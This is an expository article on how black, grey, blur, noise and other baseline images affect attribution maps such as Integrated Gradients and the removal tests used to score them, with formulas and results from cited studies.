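# Noise and blank baselines in the evaluation of image explanations

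## What a baseline image is and why explanation tests need one

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for every label on a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "killer whale". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why a photograph got a particular label. An attribution method tries to explain a classifier's output for one photograph. It produces an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, which is an array that scores how much each pixel contributed to the output.

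To measure what a pixel contributed, researchers have to estimate what the classifier would have returned without it. They can't remove the pixel, so they replace it with other values. Those values are the baseline, which may be a black image, a grey one, a blurred copy of the photograph, or random noise. Researchers need a baseline both to compute most attribution maps and to test whether a map is good. The choice of baseline changes the maps and can also change which attribution method scores best in the test.

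### One photograph and its map

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee ran the Inception V4 network on a photograph of a goldfinch. The network sorts images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its top answer is right more than 80% of the time. It classified the goldfinch correctly with high confidence. They made an attribution map with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the network's gradients along a path from a baseline to the photograph. Whiter pixels in the map are more important.

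The map is a bit strange because it highlights the green background behind the bird. In the map for another photograph, of a killer whale, the black parts of the whale get no emphasis. The network may really use foliage to recognise goldfinches and something other than black skin to recognise killer whales, or the maps may be wrong. There is good reason to suspect the whale map, because Integrated Gradients with a black baseline image gives black pixels no importance, however the network uses them.

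### Why "without this pixel" has no built-in meaning

A classifier receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, and needs all of them. No value in the allowed range marks a pixel as missing, and setting a pixel's three numbers to zero makes it black.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, state the problem formally. A trained model is a function $f$ of a complete input $x$. To talk about its output given only some set $S$ of the pixels, one needs a different function $F$, which must not depend on anything outside $S$. A common way to build one is

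$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}),$$

where $x_S$ stands for the pixels that stay, $\bar S$ for the positions of the removed ones, and $r$ for the baseline that supplies values there. Nothing in $f$ determines $r$. Whoever runs the analysis has to pick it.

Researchers call the absence of a feature "missingness", which is hard to represent in images. You can delete a word from a sentence and still have a sentence, but Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that a convolutional network cannot skip a removed region, because it slides small filters across a contiguous grid. They list the usual substitutes (black, a random colour, noise, blur) and find no clear justification for any of them. Black is popular because of a rule of thumb that inputs near zero are neutral for a simple model. That reasoning is less reliable once the model has additive bias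 terms, or once only part of the image is black.

Sturmfels and colleagues give an example from outside vision. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from medical measurements, including blood sugar, and an analyst enters zero for missing values. The analyst means "unknown", but a real blood sugar of zero would be fatal. Colours have a milder version of this problem, because black and grey both occur in real photographs and a classifier can use them as evidence of what a photograph shows. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore concludes that any fixed colour is a questionable way to represent missing information.

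### Two places where a baseline enters

In an attribution method, the baseline is the reference image that the explanation is relative to. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline by how people assign blame: we call something a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. They therefore define an attribution using two inputs, the photograph $x$ and a reference $x'$. They advise choosing an $x'$ that scores near zero and conveys "a complete absence of signal". By their account, a black image and an image of pure noise both qualify, though black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sum up the reference with the question "Compared to what?" and argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

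Methods that don't use gradients also need a baseline. Occlusion sets a region of the image to zero and records how the score changes. LIME switches regions of the image on and off and fits a linear model to the results. It usually fills the "off" regions with grey.

Removal tests also use a baseline. A removal test takes a finished attribution map, overwrites pixels in the order the map gives, and tracks the classifier's score. The replacement values are called the fill. The two best-known removal tests are Deletion, which starts from the full photograph, and Insertion, which starts from the fill. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023), for example, ran Deletion in steps of 5% of the pixels until 45% were replaced, using the average value of each colour channel as the fill. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) also uses channel averages but replaces the least relevant pixels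 first, up to 90% of the image.

Papers use the word "baseline" for both the reference in an attribution method and the fill in a test, though either can be changed without changing the other. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021), which used tabular data rather than images, gave four attribution methods six kinds of reference and scored all the results with one test that always used random noise as the fill. Any difference in a method's scores therefore came from the reference. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) left every attribution method on its default settings and scored the maps with eleven different fills, so any difference in a map's scores came from the fill.

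### Why there is no answer key

An attribution map cannot be graded against a correct map, because nobody has one. People can label what a photograph shows and draw a box around it, but the evidence a network relies on is internal to the network and need not lie inside the box. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that if a classifier exploits an object's surroundings, an accurate map will score poorly on overlap with the box. Sundararajan and colleagues had a case like this, in which the map for a cabbage butterfly also highlighted pixels on the leaf. Akter et al. (2026) apply the same caution to tumours in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They accept better overlap with a lesion as evidence about where a map points, but not by itself as evidence that the classifier relies more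 on the lesion.

Researchers want to know how faithful a map is, meaning how well it reflects what the model used. They cannot observe this directly, so they overwrite the pixels that the map ranks highest. If the model's score barely changes, the map was probably wrong. These tests matter most when someone will act on the map. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, used removal tests to compare seven attribution methods on a breast MRI classifier, because a heatmap that highlights a lesion can mislead a clinician if the lesion had little effect on the prediction.

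A photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey looks like nothing in the training data. Researchers call such an input out of distribution. The classifier still returns scores for it, but they are hard to interpret. Nielsen and colleagues note that the overwritten pixels create sharp contrasts that the network never learned to process. A drop in the score may therefore mean that the important evidence is gone, or it may mean that the picture looks unnatural. Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on empirical tests for this reason. Every test they could think of mixed up errors from the altered data, the model and the attribution method, so they argued for their method from axioms.

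A good fill therefore has to remove information while keeping the image reasonably normal. According to Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, the ideal fill removes information without adding spurious structure and does not push the image far from real data. Picard and colleagues use nearly the same two criteria. These criteria conflict. For example, *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) explains that a slight blur adds almost no artifacts but removes almost no information, while a very strong blur leaves something close to a flat colour.

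### The common baselines

The table covers the eleven fills of Picard and colleagues, with the two kinds of pixel shuffling in one row. It also includes white and blur, which are common elsewhere. Most of these can also serve as reference images. Two rows involve the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. The magnitude of each wave is its strength, and the phase is where its crests fall.

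| Baseline | What replaces the missing pixels | What it should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Black (zero) | The value 0 | An empty picture with no objects in it |
| White | The highest pixel value | The same idea from the bright end of the range |
| Dataset mean | The average colour of the whole dataset, roughly grey for natural photographs | A typical value, far from either extreme |
| Image mean | The average colour of this photograph | A patch that matches the picture's overall tint |
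| Median | The median colour of the dataset | A typical value that extreme pixels hardly affect |
| Random colour | One colour, picked at random | No standing preference for any colour |
| Uniform noise | Independent draws, all values between 0 and 1 equally likely | No preferred colour and no shapes |
| Gaussian noise | Independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | The same, with values clustered around a centre |
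| Blur | A weighted average of each pixel and its neighbours | Less detail, in a picture that still resembles a photograph |
| Shuffled pixels | The photograph's own pixels in random order, across the whole image or within a small area | The right colours without the shapes |
| Scrambled phase | The photograph with its Fourier phases in random order | The same wave strengths without the layout |
| Scrambled magnitude | The photograph with its Fourier magnitudes in random order | The same wave positions with the wrong strengths |

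Names such as "black" and "white" can mislead, because a network usually receives rescaled numbers rather than raw colours. If the rescaling subtracts the dataset mean, filling with 0 gives the mean colour, not black. Poolpol and colleagues standardised their MRI scans and set "black" to −10 and "white" to +10, both outside the range of their test images. They also tried the darkest value in each scan, which many people would have called black. Gaussian noise can also fall outside the image range. If pixels run from 0 to 1, about two thirds of draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 do so. Uniform noise stays inside that range, but its mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of about 0.29 may not match those of real photographs. For that reason, Samek and colleagues also tried noise from a Dirichlet distribution, which they adapted to preserve the colour statistics of images.

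Some baselines do not strictly remove the pixels they replace. Covert and colleagues point out that blur breaks their requirement for $F$, since the blurred values still depend on the pixels that are supposed to be gone. A large smooth object such as a mountain is still largely visible after blurring. By the same standard, the image mean, the shuffles and the Fourier scrambles fail too, because each is computed from the original photograph. The practical effect varies a lot, since one average colour reveals far less than a blurred mountain does.

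### Three meanings of "noise baseline"

Papers use "noise baseline" or "random baseline" for three different things, and mixing them up can make a result unintelligible.

Replacement noise overwrites the original pixels with random values. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, write it with a mask $m$ that is 1 where a pixel $u$ stays and 0 where it goes:

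$$m(u)\,x_0(u) + (1 - m(u))\,\eta(u),$$

where $x_0$ is the photograph and $\eta(u)$ is a fresh random draw for each pixel. At $m(u) = 0$ the original value has dropped out of the formula. A pixel of 0.8 and a draw of 0.3 give 0.3, and a pixel of 0.1 with the same draw would also give 0.3.

Additive noise adds a random value to each pixel. Adding 0.3 to pixels of 0.8 and 0.1 gives 1.1 and 0.4, so the bright pixel is still brighter than the dark one. The stronger the noise, the less of the picture survives. Sturmfels and colleagues use additive noise in their "Gaussian baseline", which draws each pixel from a bell curve centred on its original value and cut off at the limits of the valid range. As they widen the curve, it approaches uniform noise, so at the extreme additive noise becomes replacement noise. Picard and colleagues use "uniform noise" for both kinds. In their list of fills it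 replaces the pixel, but in their theorem it is added to the pixel. The two need separate analysis because additive noise keeps the original value in the sum.

A random-ranking control is a map of random scores, not a fill. It takes the place of a real attribution map in the test to show how well chance alone would do. The "random baseline" of Nielsen and colleagues is a control of this kind. They use Gaussian noise as the map and replace the pixels it selects with the channel mean, so the noise itself never enters the photograph.

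A removal score is hard to interpret without a random ranking for comparison. Poolpol and colleagues report Deletion as an area under the curve of the classifier's confidence, where lower is better. Their best scores were similar with two different fills, but the margins over a random ranking were not. With the black fill, the best attribution method scored 0.346, barely better than the random ranking's 0.355. With the minimum-intensity fill, the best method scored 0.323 and the random ranking scored 0.476.

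## Reference images inside attribution methods

The effect of a reference image is easiest to follow in Integrated Gradients, because the reference appears in the formula. Take a photograph $x$, a reference $x'$, and a network whose score for the predicted class is $f$. The attribution of input value $i$ (one colour channel of one pixel) is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

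To compute it, one first makes a series of images that lead from the reference to the photograph. The image is the reference at $\alpha = 0$, the photograph at $\alpha = 1$, and an even mix of the two at $\alpha = 0.5$. With a black reference, the series shows the photograph getting brighter. One then takes the gradient at each image, the rate at which the score changes as value $i$ increases. The attribution is the average of these gradients, multiplied by the difference between photograph and reference at $i$. In practice a finite number of images replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 usually bring the result within 5% of the exact one.

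Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of inputs between the reference and the actual input because a network's score can flatten out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. This score climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a method that used only that gradient would give the input no attribution. With a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, for an average of 0.5. Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by the difference between the input and the reference, which is 2, and the resulting attribution of 1 equals the whole rise in the score.

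The scores of image networks flatten out in the same way. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the score of Inception V4 along the path and found that it rose steeply at small $\alpha$ and then barely changed. Most of the attribution therefore comes from images that still look a lot like the reference. So the reference not only sets the multiplier in front of the integral but also determines the images at which the gradients are computed.

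### Completeness holds for any reference

Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The proof is short. Write $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the score along the path. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating from 0 to 1 gives $f(x) - f(x')$ on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right.

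The proof requires $f$ to be reasonably smooth, but it holds for any reference image $x'$. Completeness is a good check on the arithmetic, because if the attributions don't add up to the difference in scores, the series had too few images. It doesn't help in choosing a reference, since a black image, a noise image and an unrelated photograph all satisfy it.

Even two references with the same score can lead to different attributions. Suppose the score is $x_1 x_2$, which is high only when both pixels are bright, and both pixels equal 1 in the photograph. The references $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ both score 0, and the attributions add up to 1 in both cases. With $(0, 0)$, each pixel gets 1/2, but with $(1, 0)$, the first pixel gets 0 and the second gets 1.

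A near-zero score isn't enough to make an image a suitable reference. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" was zero. If that photograph were the reference for a picture of an elephant, the attributions could contain traces of the microscope. The researchers therefore also ask that a reference contain no signal, but they don't define this mathematically.

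### Blindness to the reference colour

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into the difference from the reference multiplied by the accumulated gradients. Where a pixel has the same value in the photograph and the reference, the difference is zero, so its attribution is zero even if its accumulated gradients are large.

That is why the black parts of the killer whale were blank in its map. The same thing happens with other colours. Sturmfels and colleagues let readers pick any colour for the reference, and the parts of the object in that colour drop out of the map. A reference is meant to give missing features no credit, but a black reference also gives none to black pixels that are part of the whale.

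If a patient's blood sugar reading is zero and the reference is all zeros, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero, even though that reading may be the main reason the model predicts a high risk.

Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) faced the same problem with skin-cancer images in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*. Their network classified skin lesions into three types, including melanoma, which is often very dark. They argue from the formula that a black reference would give a melanoma almost no attribution, because its pixels are already close to black. They used noise references instead and judged the maps by eye.

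Pixels that nearly match the reference also get less credit. With a black reference, a pixel of value 0.1 has a tenth of the multiplier of a white pixel, so with equal gradients it gets a tenth of the credit. Sarpong and Commey object that such a map doesn't distinguish "important to the model" from "not equal to zero". In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) call the problem "baseline blindness" and show it on a photograph of a dark ski mask.

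### What noise fixes, and what it adds

A noise image has no single colour, so it can match parts of the photograph only by chance. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a uniform random draw lands within 0.05 of a typical value about one time in ten. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that is roughly 15,000 of the 150,528 values. All three channels of a pixel come that close about one time in a thousand, so around 50 pixels almost vanish from the map for reasons unrelated to the network.

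A noise baseline also produces a more general speckle. If two neighbouring pixels both have a value of 0.8, and the noise is 0.7 at the first and 0.2 at the second, their multipliers are 0.1 and 0.6. With equal gradients, the second pixel gets six times the credit of the first, and a different random image could reverse that.

The obvious remedy is to draw many noise images and average the maps. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, measured how much this helps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They scored faithfulness with a removal test that replaced 30 square regions with uniform noise, and they separately measured how much each map varied between neighbouring pixels. Lower is better in both columns. These are their figures for one of their two networks, DenseNet121:

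| Reference | Removal score | Roughness of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 23.63 | 1.52 |
| Noise, 1 draw | 21.51 | 1.62 |
| Noise, 5 draws | 21.54 | 1.52 |
| Noise, 10 draws | 21.46 | 1.45 |
| Noise, 20 draws | 21.43 | 1.39 |

Nearly all the gain in the removal score came from the first draw. That draw also made the map rougher than the zero reference did, and more draws then smoothed it. The other network, ResNet152, showed the same pattern. The test may understate the benefit of averaging, because it ranked regions of 15 by 15 pixels by their mean attribution, which already evens out much of the speckle. The fill and the reference were both uniform noise, and a map tends to score better when its reference resembles the fill.

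Averaging over references leads to a method called expected gradients, which Sturmfels and colleagues credit to Erion and colleagues. The idea is that the average over references and the average along each path can be one average. Let $D$ be the distribution that supplies the references. Then

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

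In practice, one draws a random reference and a random $\alpha$, computes one gradient, and repeats this a few hundred times. The attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average score of the references. They take more samples to converge than those of ordinary Integrated Gradients, because both the reference and $\alpha$ are random.

Averaging over many noise images removes accidental matches between a pixel and its reference, but the method can still give zero attribution to pixels of a particular value. In a linear model, the gradient $w_i$ is the same everywhere, so expected gradients with uniform noise gives $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$. A flat mid-grey reference gives the same result, and in both cases a mid-grey pixel gets zero attribution. In a real network, the gradient changes from one noise image to the next, so the two references give different maps, and how much they differ depends on the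 network.

Averaging over references gives them all equal weight. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) instead weights each candidate by a fitness score. Its candidates include black, white, the photograph's median colour, the average colour of its four corners, and random images.

### Noise around the photograph, and SmoothGrad

Sturmfels and colleagues make a Gaussian reference by adding noise to the photograph. With this reference, expected gradients becomes very similar to SmoothGrad, a method that people usually think of as having no reference. SmoothGrad adds noise to the photograph many times, makes a map each time, and averages the maps.

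Ignore the cut-off at the limits of the valid range, and write the reference as $x' = x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0. The difference from the reference is then $x - x' = -\varepsilon$, and the image at position $\alpha$ on the path is

$$x' + \alpha(x - x') = x + \varepsilon - \alpha\varepsilon = x + (1 - \alpha)\varepsilon.$$

Here are the terms that the two methods average, using the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the image:

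$$\text{expected gradients: } -\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{SmoothGrad: } (x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Sturmfels and colleagues omit the minus sign, which doesn't affect their maps because they plot absolute values. Expected gradients and SmoothGrad both take gradients at noisy copies of the photograph, but expected gradients uses every strength of noise between zero and the full amount, while SmoothGrad always uses the full amount. They also multiply the gradients by different things, which is an important difference. In a linear model, the expected-gradients terms average to zero for every pixel, because the noise is as often positive as negative. The map of a real network therefore comes entirely from how the network's gradient changes near the photograph.

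SmoothTaylor, which Goh and colleagues propose, multiplies the gradient by the noise, like expected gradients, and always uses the full amount of noise, like SmoothGrad. It works well only with the right amount of noise. With 100 draws on DenseNet121, the removal score was 21.25 at a standard deviation of 0.5, but 23.45 at 0.0001 and 23.54 at 2, about as bad as Integrated Gradients from zero.

Goh and colleagues offer one of two explanations for why noise makes the maps smoother. A network built from ReLUs is linear within small zones, and its gradient changes almost at random from one zone to the next. Averaging over many zones cancels some of that randomness. With very weak noise, every sample stays in the same zone as the photograph, so averaging has no effect. This fits their results at low noise levels.

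Sturmfels and colleagues instead offer a possible reason for the smoothness, based on an assumption about missing pixels. Independent noise treats every pixel as unrelated to its neighbours, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost the same. A network can often use one pixel from a patch and ignore the rest. If noise breaks the link between them, each pixel has to contribute separately, and the credit may spread more evenly over the object. If they are right, some of the smoothness comes from this assumption and doesn't reflect how the network treats real photographs.

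### Other references and their biases

The maximum-distance reference avoids blindness to pixels that match the reference by making every value as different as possible from the photograph. Values below 0.5 become 1 and values above 0.5 become 0, so the multiplier, which is the difference between the photograph and the reference, is never smaller than 0.5 in magnitude. The result is a two-tone negative of the photograph, with the outline of the object still visible. Sturmfels and colleagues, who tried this reference, concede that it doesn't represent missing information.

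**Blur.** A blurred copy looks more like missing information to a person, but it favours fine detail. A pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when blurred, so it gets a small multiplier. The middle of a large black patch stays black, so the flank of the killer whale would still get little attribution.

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, use blur in a different way. In their Blur Integrated Gradients, the photograph gradually comes into focus, where ordinary Integrated Gradients would fade it in from a reference. If $L(\alpha)$ is the photograph after a Gaussian blur of scale $\alpha$, the attribution of a pixel is

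$$\mathrm{BlurIG} = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial f(L(\alpha))}{\partial L(\alpha)}\,\frac{\partial L(\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

"Attribution in Scale and Space" describes its method, Blur Integrated Gradients, as removing the need for a reference. Nobody has to pick a colour, but the path still starts at a version of the photograph so blurred that it holds almost no information. The advantage is that the path is no longer a straight line, so a pixel's value can change along the way and earn credit even if it ends where it started.

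Their main argument is about the images between the two ends, and it borrows a condition from scale-space theory, the mathematics of viewing an image at different levels of detail. Removing information should create no new local peaks or dips in brightness, because these make up edges and textures. Gaussian blur meets the condition. Fading to black also creates no new peaks or dips, though it can deepen existing ones. Fading to noise does create new ones, and the network may respond to them as if they were features. In their starfish example, Integrated Gradients with a random reference highlights areas away from the starfish. They call averaging over several noise images a heuristic fix that also takes more computing time.

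The blur path also shows the level of detail at which a network recognises an object. For a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution built up between blur widths of 6 and 3. For a Maltese dog, most of it built up between 3 and 0, presumably because dog breeds differ in fine detail.

**Training images.** Drawing references from the training data avoids flat colours and noise, which don't resemble photographs. Sturmfels and colleagues favour this on theoretical grounds, since supervised learning already assumes that training and test images come from one distribution. Each reference is realistic, but the images along the path blend it with the input and don't look like real photographs. Training images also contain objects, sometimes of the same class as the input. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which works on tissue slides, notes that a same-class reference can hide the features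 that define the class, and that a dataset mean leans towards the most common class.

**Maximum entropy.** Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, proposes a reference that is uninformative to the network, whereas the references above look uninformative to a person or typical of the data. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes, and is highest when every class is equally likely. Tan starts with an image, adjusts it by gradient ascent until the entropy of the prediction is as high as possible, and uses the result as the reference for every photograph. Tan also suggests that zero often works because, for some networks but not all, the flat image that makes the network most uncertain lies near zero.

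The definition depends only on the output, so the microscope problem applies here too. An image full of structure can produce a neutral output, and many different images may produce equally neutral outputs.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses a prediction that gives every class the same probability as its reference, instead of a fixed image. The method changes the photograph in small steps so that the network's prediction follows the shortest path to this reference, and it adds up the gradients along the way. It measures the path by Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The steps still end at an image, and completeness holds relative to that image even if its prediction isn't exactly even. Across six ImageNet networks, the clearest gain was on the Magnitude Aligned Scoring metric. On removal tests and infidelity, the method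 was competitive but not clearly ahead.

### Early tests of references

In 2020, Sturmfels and colleagues ran one of the first systematic comparisons of reference images. They used each reference to make maps for 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 classified correctly. They then replaced the top-ranked pixels, once with the mean and once with a blurred copy, and tracked the score. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other references. The blur reference also did well, especially when the fill was blurred too. They asked whether uniform noise would benefit in the same way from a uniform-noise fill, but did not test this.

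Another test overwrote a box around the centre of mass of each map. Maps made with the different references all scored about the same, and only slightly better than random maps. This is probably because the object is usually in the middle of the picture, and so is the centre of mass of a random map.

They did not name a best method from these comparisons. They gave every method 500 samples, although a fixed reference needs fewer than a random one to produce a stable map, and they tried only one strength of blur and one of Gaussian noise. They also didn't trust visual judgments of the maps. To demonstrate the problem, they trained a network on handwritten digits after encoding the correct answer in the brightness of the top left corner. An edge detector produced a convincing outline of the digit, while expected gradients highlighted the corner that the network actually used.

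Noise references had mixed results in other early tests. On tabular data, Haug and colleagues found that the uniform and maximum-distance references often failed to beat a random ranking. Their test replaced removed features with random noise, so the uniform reference did poorly even though it resembled the fill. They suggest that uniform draws imitate tabular data poorly because each column has its own distribution.

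Tan compared eleven references on three networks. The score was based on how much the network's uncertainty rose as the maximum-entropy image replaced the top-ranked pixels, and higher is better:

| Reference | Digits, fully connected network | Digits, convolutional network | CIFAR10 photographs, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking (control) | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
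| Maximum distance | 0.131 | 0.382 | 0.379 |
| Blur | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Uniform noise | 0.210 | 0.471 | 0.447 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |

Uniform noise did worse than a zero reference on handwritten digits and clearly better on small colour photographs. The reason isn't obvious, though a digit on an empty background is an unusual kind of image that suits a zero reference well. On ResNet18, Gaussian noise narrowly beat Tan's maximum-entropy reference, even though the test used that reference as the fill.

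### Is noise any more natural than black?

Although their own figures supported noise over zero, Goh and colleagues doubt that noise is a better reference in principle. They argue that a black image is an outlier for most networks, but so is uniform noise, because no training photograph looks like it. Explanations relative to noise should therefore be no more meaningful than those relative to black. They suspect that there may be no reference that both suits every photograph and resembles real data.

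This objection is stronger because the score flattens. If most of the attribution builds up near the reference, most of it comes from images that are almost pure noise or almost black, where training did little to shape the gradients.

Several recent methods try to avoid this with a generative model, a network that turns noise into realistic pictures. They run the model backwards to find the noise image that would have produced the photograph, use that image as the reference, and follow the model's curved path back to the photograph. Kavak and Wachinger separated two such methods into their components and tested them on three image datasets and two classifiers, with 48 statistical comparisons for each generative model.

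They first replaced the curved path with a straight line between the same two images. For one model, the straight line won 33 comparisons and lost 3. For the other, it won 10 and lost 13, with no detectable difference in the rest. Then they shuffled the noise images, so that each photograph got another photograph's reference. Deletion scores improved in all 12 settings. Finally, they dropped the generative model and drew one ordinary noise image per photograph. For the first model, this beat the full method in 40 comparisons and lost none. For the second, it won 23 and lost 5.

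So most of the elaborate methods' advantage over a black baseline seems to have come from starting with noise. This is only partial evidence against the outlier objection, because the study never tried a path made of natural-looking photographs. The curved paths also start in noise and pass through noisy pictures.

### How much of the gain comes from leaving black

Kavak and Wachinger's strongest method was Integrated Gradients averaged over 16 noise images. They drew Gaussian noise and clipped it to the valid range, which sets about a third of the values to the minimum or maximum. The table shows averages over their six combinations of dataset and classifier. "Correlation" is the correlation between the attributions of random groups of pixels and the drop in score when those pixels are removed. "Class overlap" is the similarity between the map and the one for a random wrong class, where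 lower is better.

| Reference and path | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation (higher is better) | Class overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, straight | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.612 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.530 |
| Training images, straight | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 | 0.478 |
| Better generative method | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.585 |
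| One noise image, straight | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.527 |
| 16 noise images, straight | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.400 |

Averaging helped much more here than it did for Goh and colleagues, partly because it used more computing time. Sixteen noise images take 1,600 gradients per photograph, while most of the other methods were nominally limited to 100. Within that smaller limit, one noise image scored better than training images on Deletion and correlation but worse on Insertion and class overlap. Extra computing can't explain all of the improvement, though. When Kavak and Wachinger used the same 1,600 gradients on 16 different paths from a single noise image, Deletion was 0.099 and correlation only 0.078.

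The comparison did not include Integrated Gradients with a flat grey reference. This gap matters because the noise averages to mid-grey, and the tests used the average colour of the training images as fill, which is also close to grey. Some of the gain may come from replacing the black reference and have little to do with noise.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) suggests that this effect is large. It reports the difference between Insertion and Deletion scores on 500 ImageNet photographs, where higher is better. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a zero reference, 0.272 with a flat image of the mean colour, and 0.304 with a blurred copy. Changing the reference from one flat colour to another raised the score by almost three quarters.

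The best reference also depended on the path. Guided Integrated Gradients, which moves the pixels with small gradients first, did best with the mean colour (0.332). The paper's own method, which brings in coarse structure before fine detail, did best with zero (0.345), the worst reference for ordinary Integrated Gradients. Its scores varied by only 0.03 across the three references, compared with 0.15 for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

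Medical researchers have been moving away from neutral references. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* uses patches from tumour-free slides as the reference to explain why a network labels a slide as tumour. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues that even a healthy example is too different, because another patient's scan differs in structure and brightness as well as in disease. It instead uses a counterfactual, a version of the input image altered so that the classifier labels it normal, and reports better attributions than with healthy samples on every dataset it tested. This is compatible with Kavak and Wachinger's result that matching references to photographs is unnecessary, because their matched references were noise images with nothing recognisable in them, while a counterfactual keeps the patient's anatomy and changes only the evidence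 of disease. The resulting map shows only what makes the scan look diseased rather than healthy.

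## Removal tests that overwrite pixels with noise

One of the first removal tests used black-and-white images, where a pixel has only two possible states, so removing a pixel meant switching it to the other state. A pixel in a colour photograph has no opposite state, so when Samek and colleagues extended the test to photographs in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, they had to choose a replacement and used random noise.

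### Region perturbation

Their test, region perturbation, starts with a photograph, its attribution map, and the classifier's score for the class it predicted. It then goes as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into small squares and rank them by attribution, highest first.
2. Overwrite the top-ranked square with uniform random values and record the new score.
3. Do the same to the next square, leaving the earlier noise in place.
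4. Stop after a fixed number of squares.

Write $r_1, \dots, r_L$ for the ranked squares and $g(x, r)$ for the function that overwrites square $r$ of image $x$. The test produces the images

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, L.$$

If the map is good, the score $f$ should fall early. Samek and colleagues measure this with the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

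$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over all photographs. The AOPC is the average drop in the score over the course of the test, and higher is better.

Suppose a photograph is divided into three squares, and the score goes from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as they are overwritten one at a time. The drops from the original score are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so the AOPC is their average, 0.425. A map that ranks the squares in the opposite order might give scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, for an AOPC of 0.275. Both runs end with the same fully overwritten image, but the better map has a higher AOPC because the score falls earlier.

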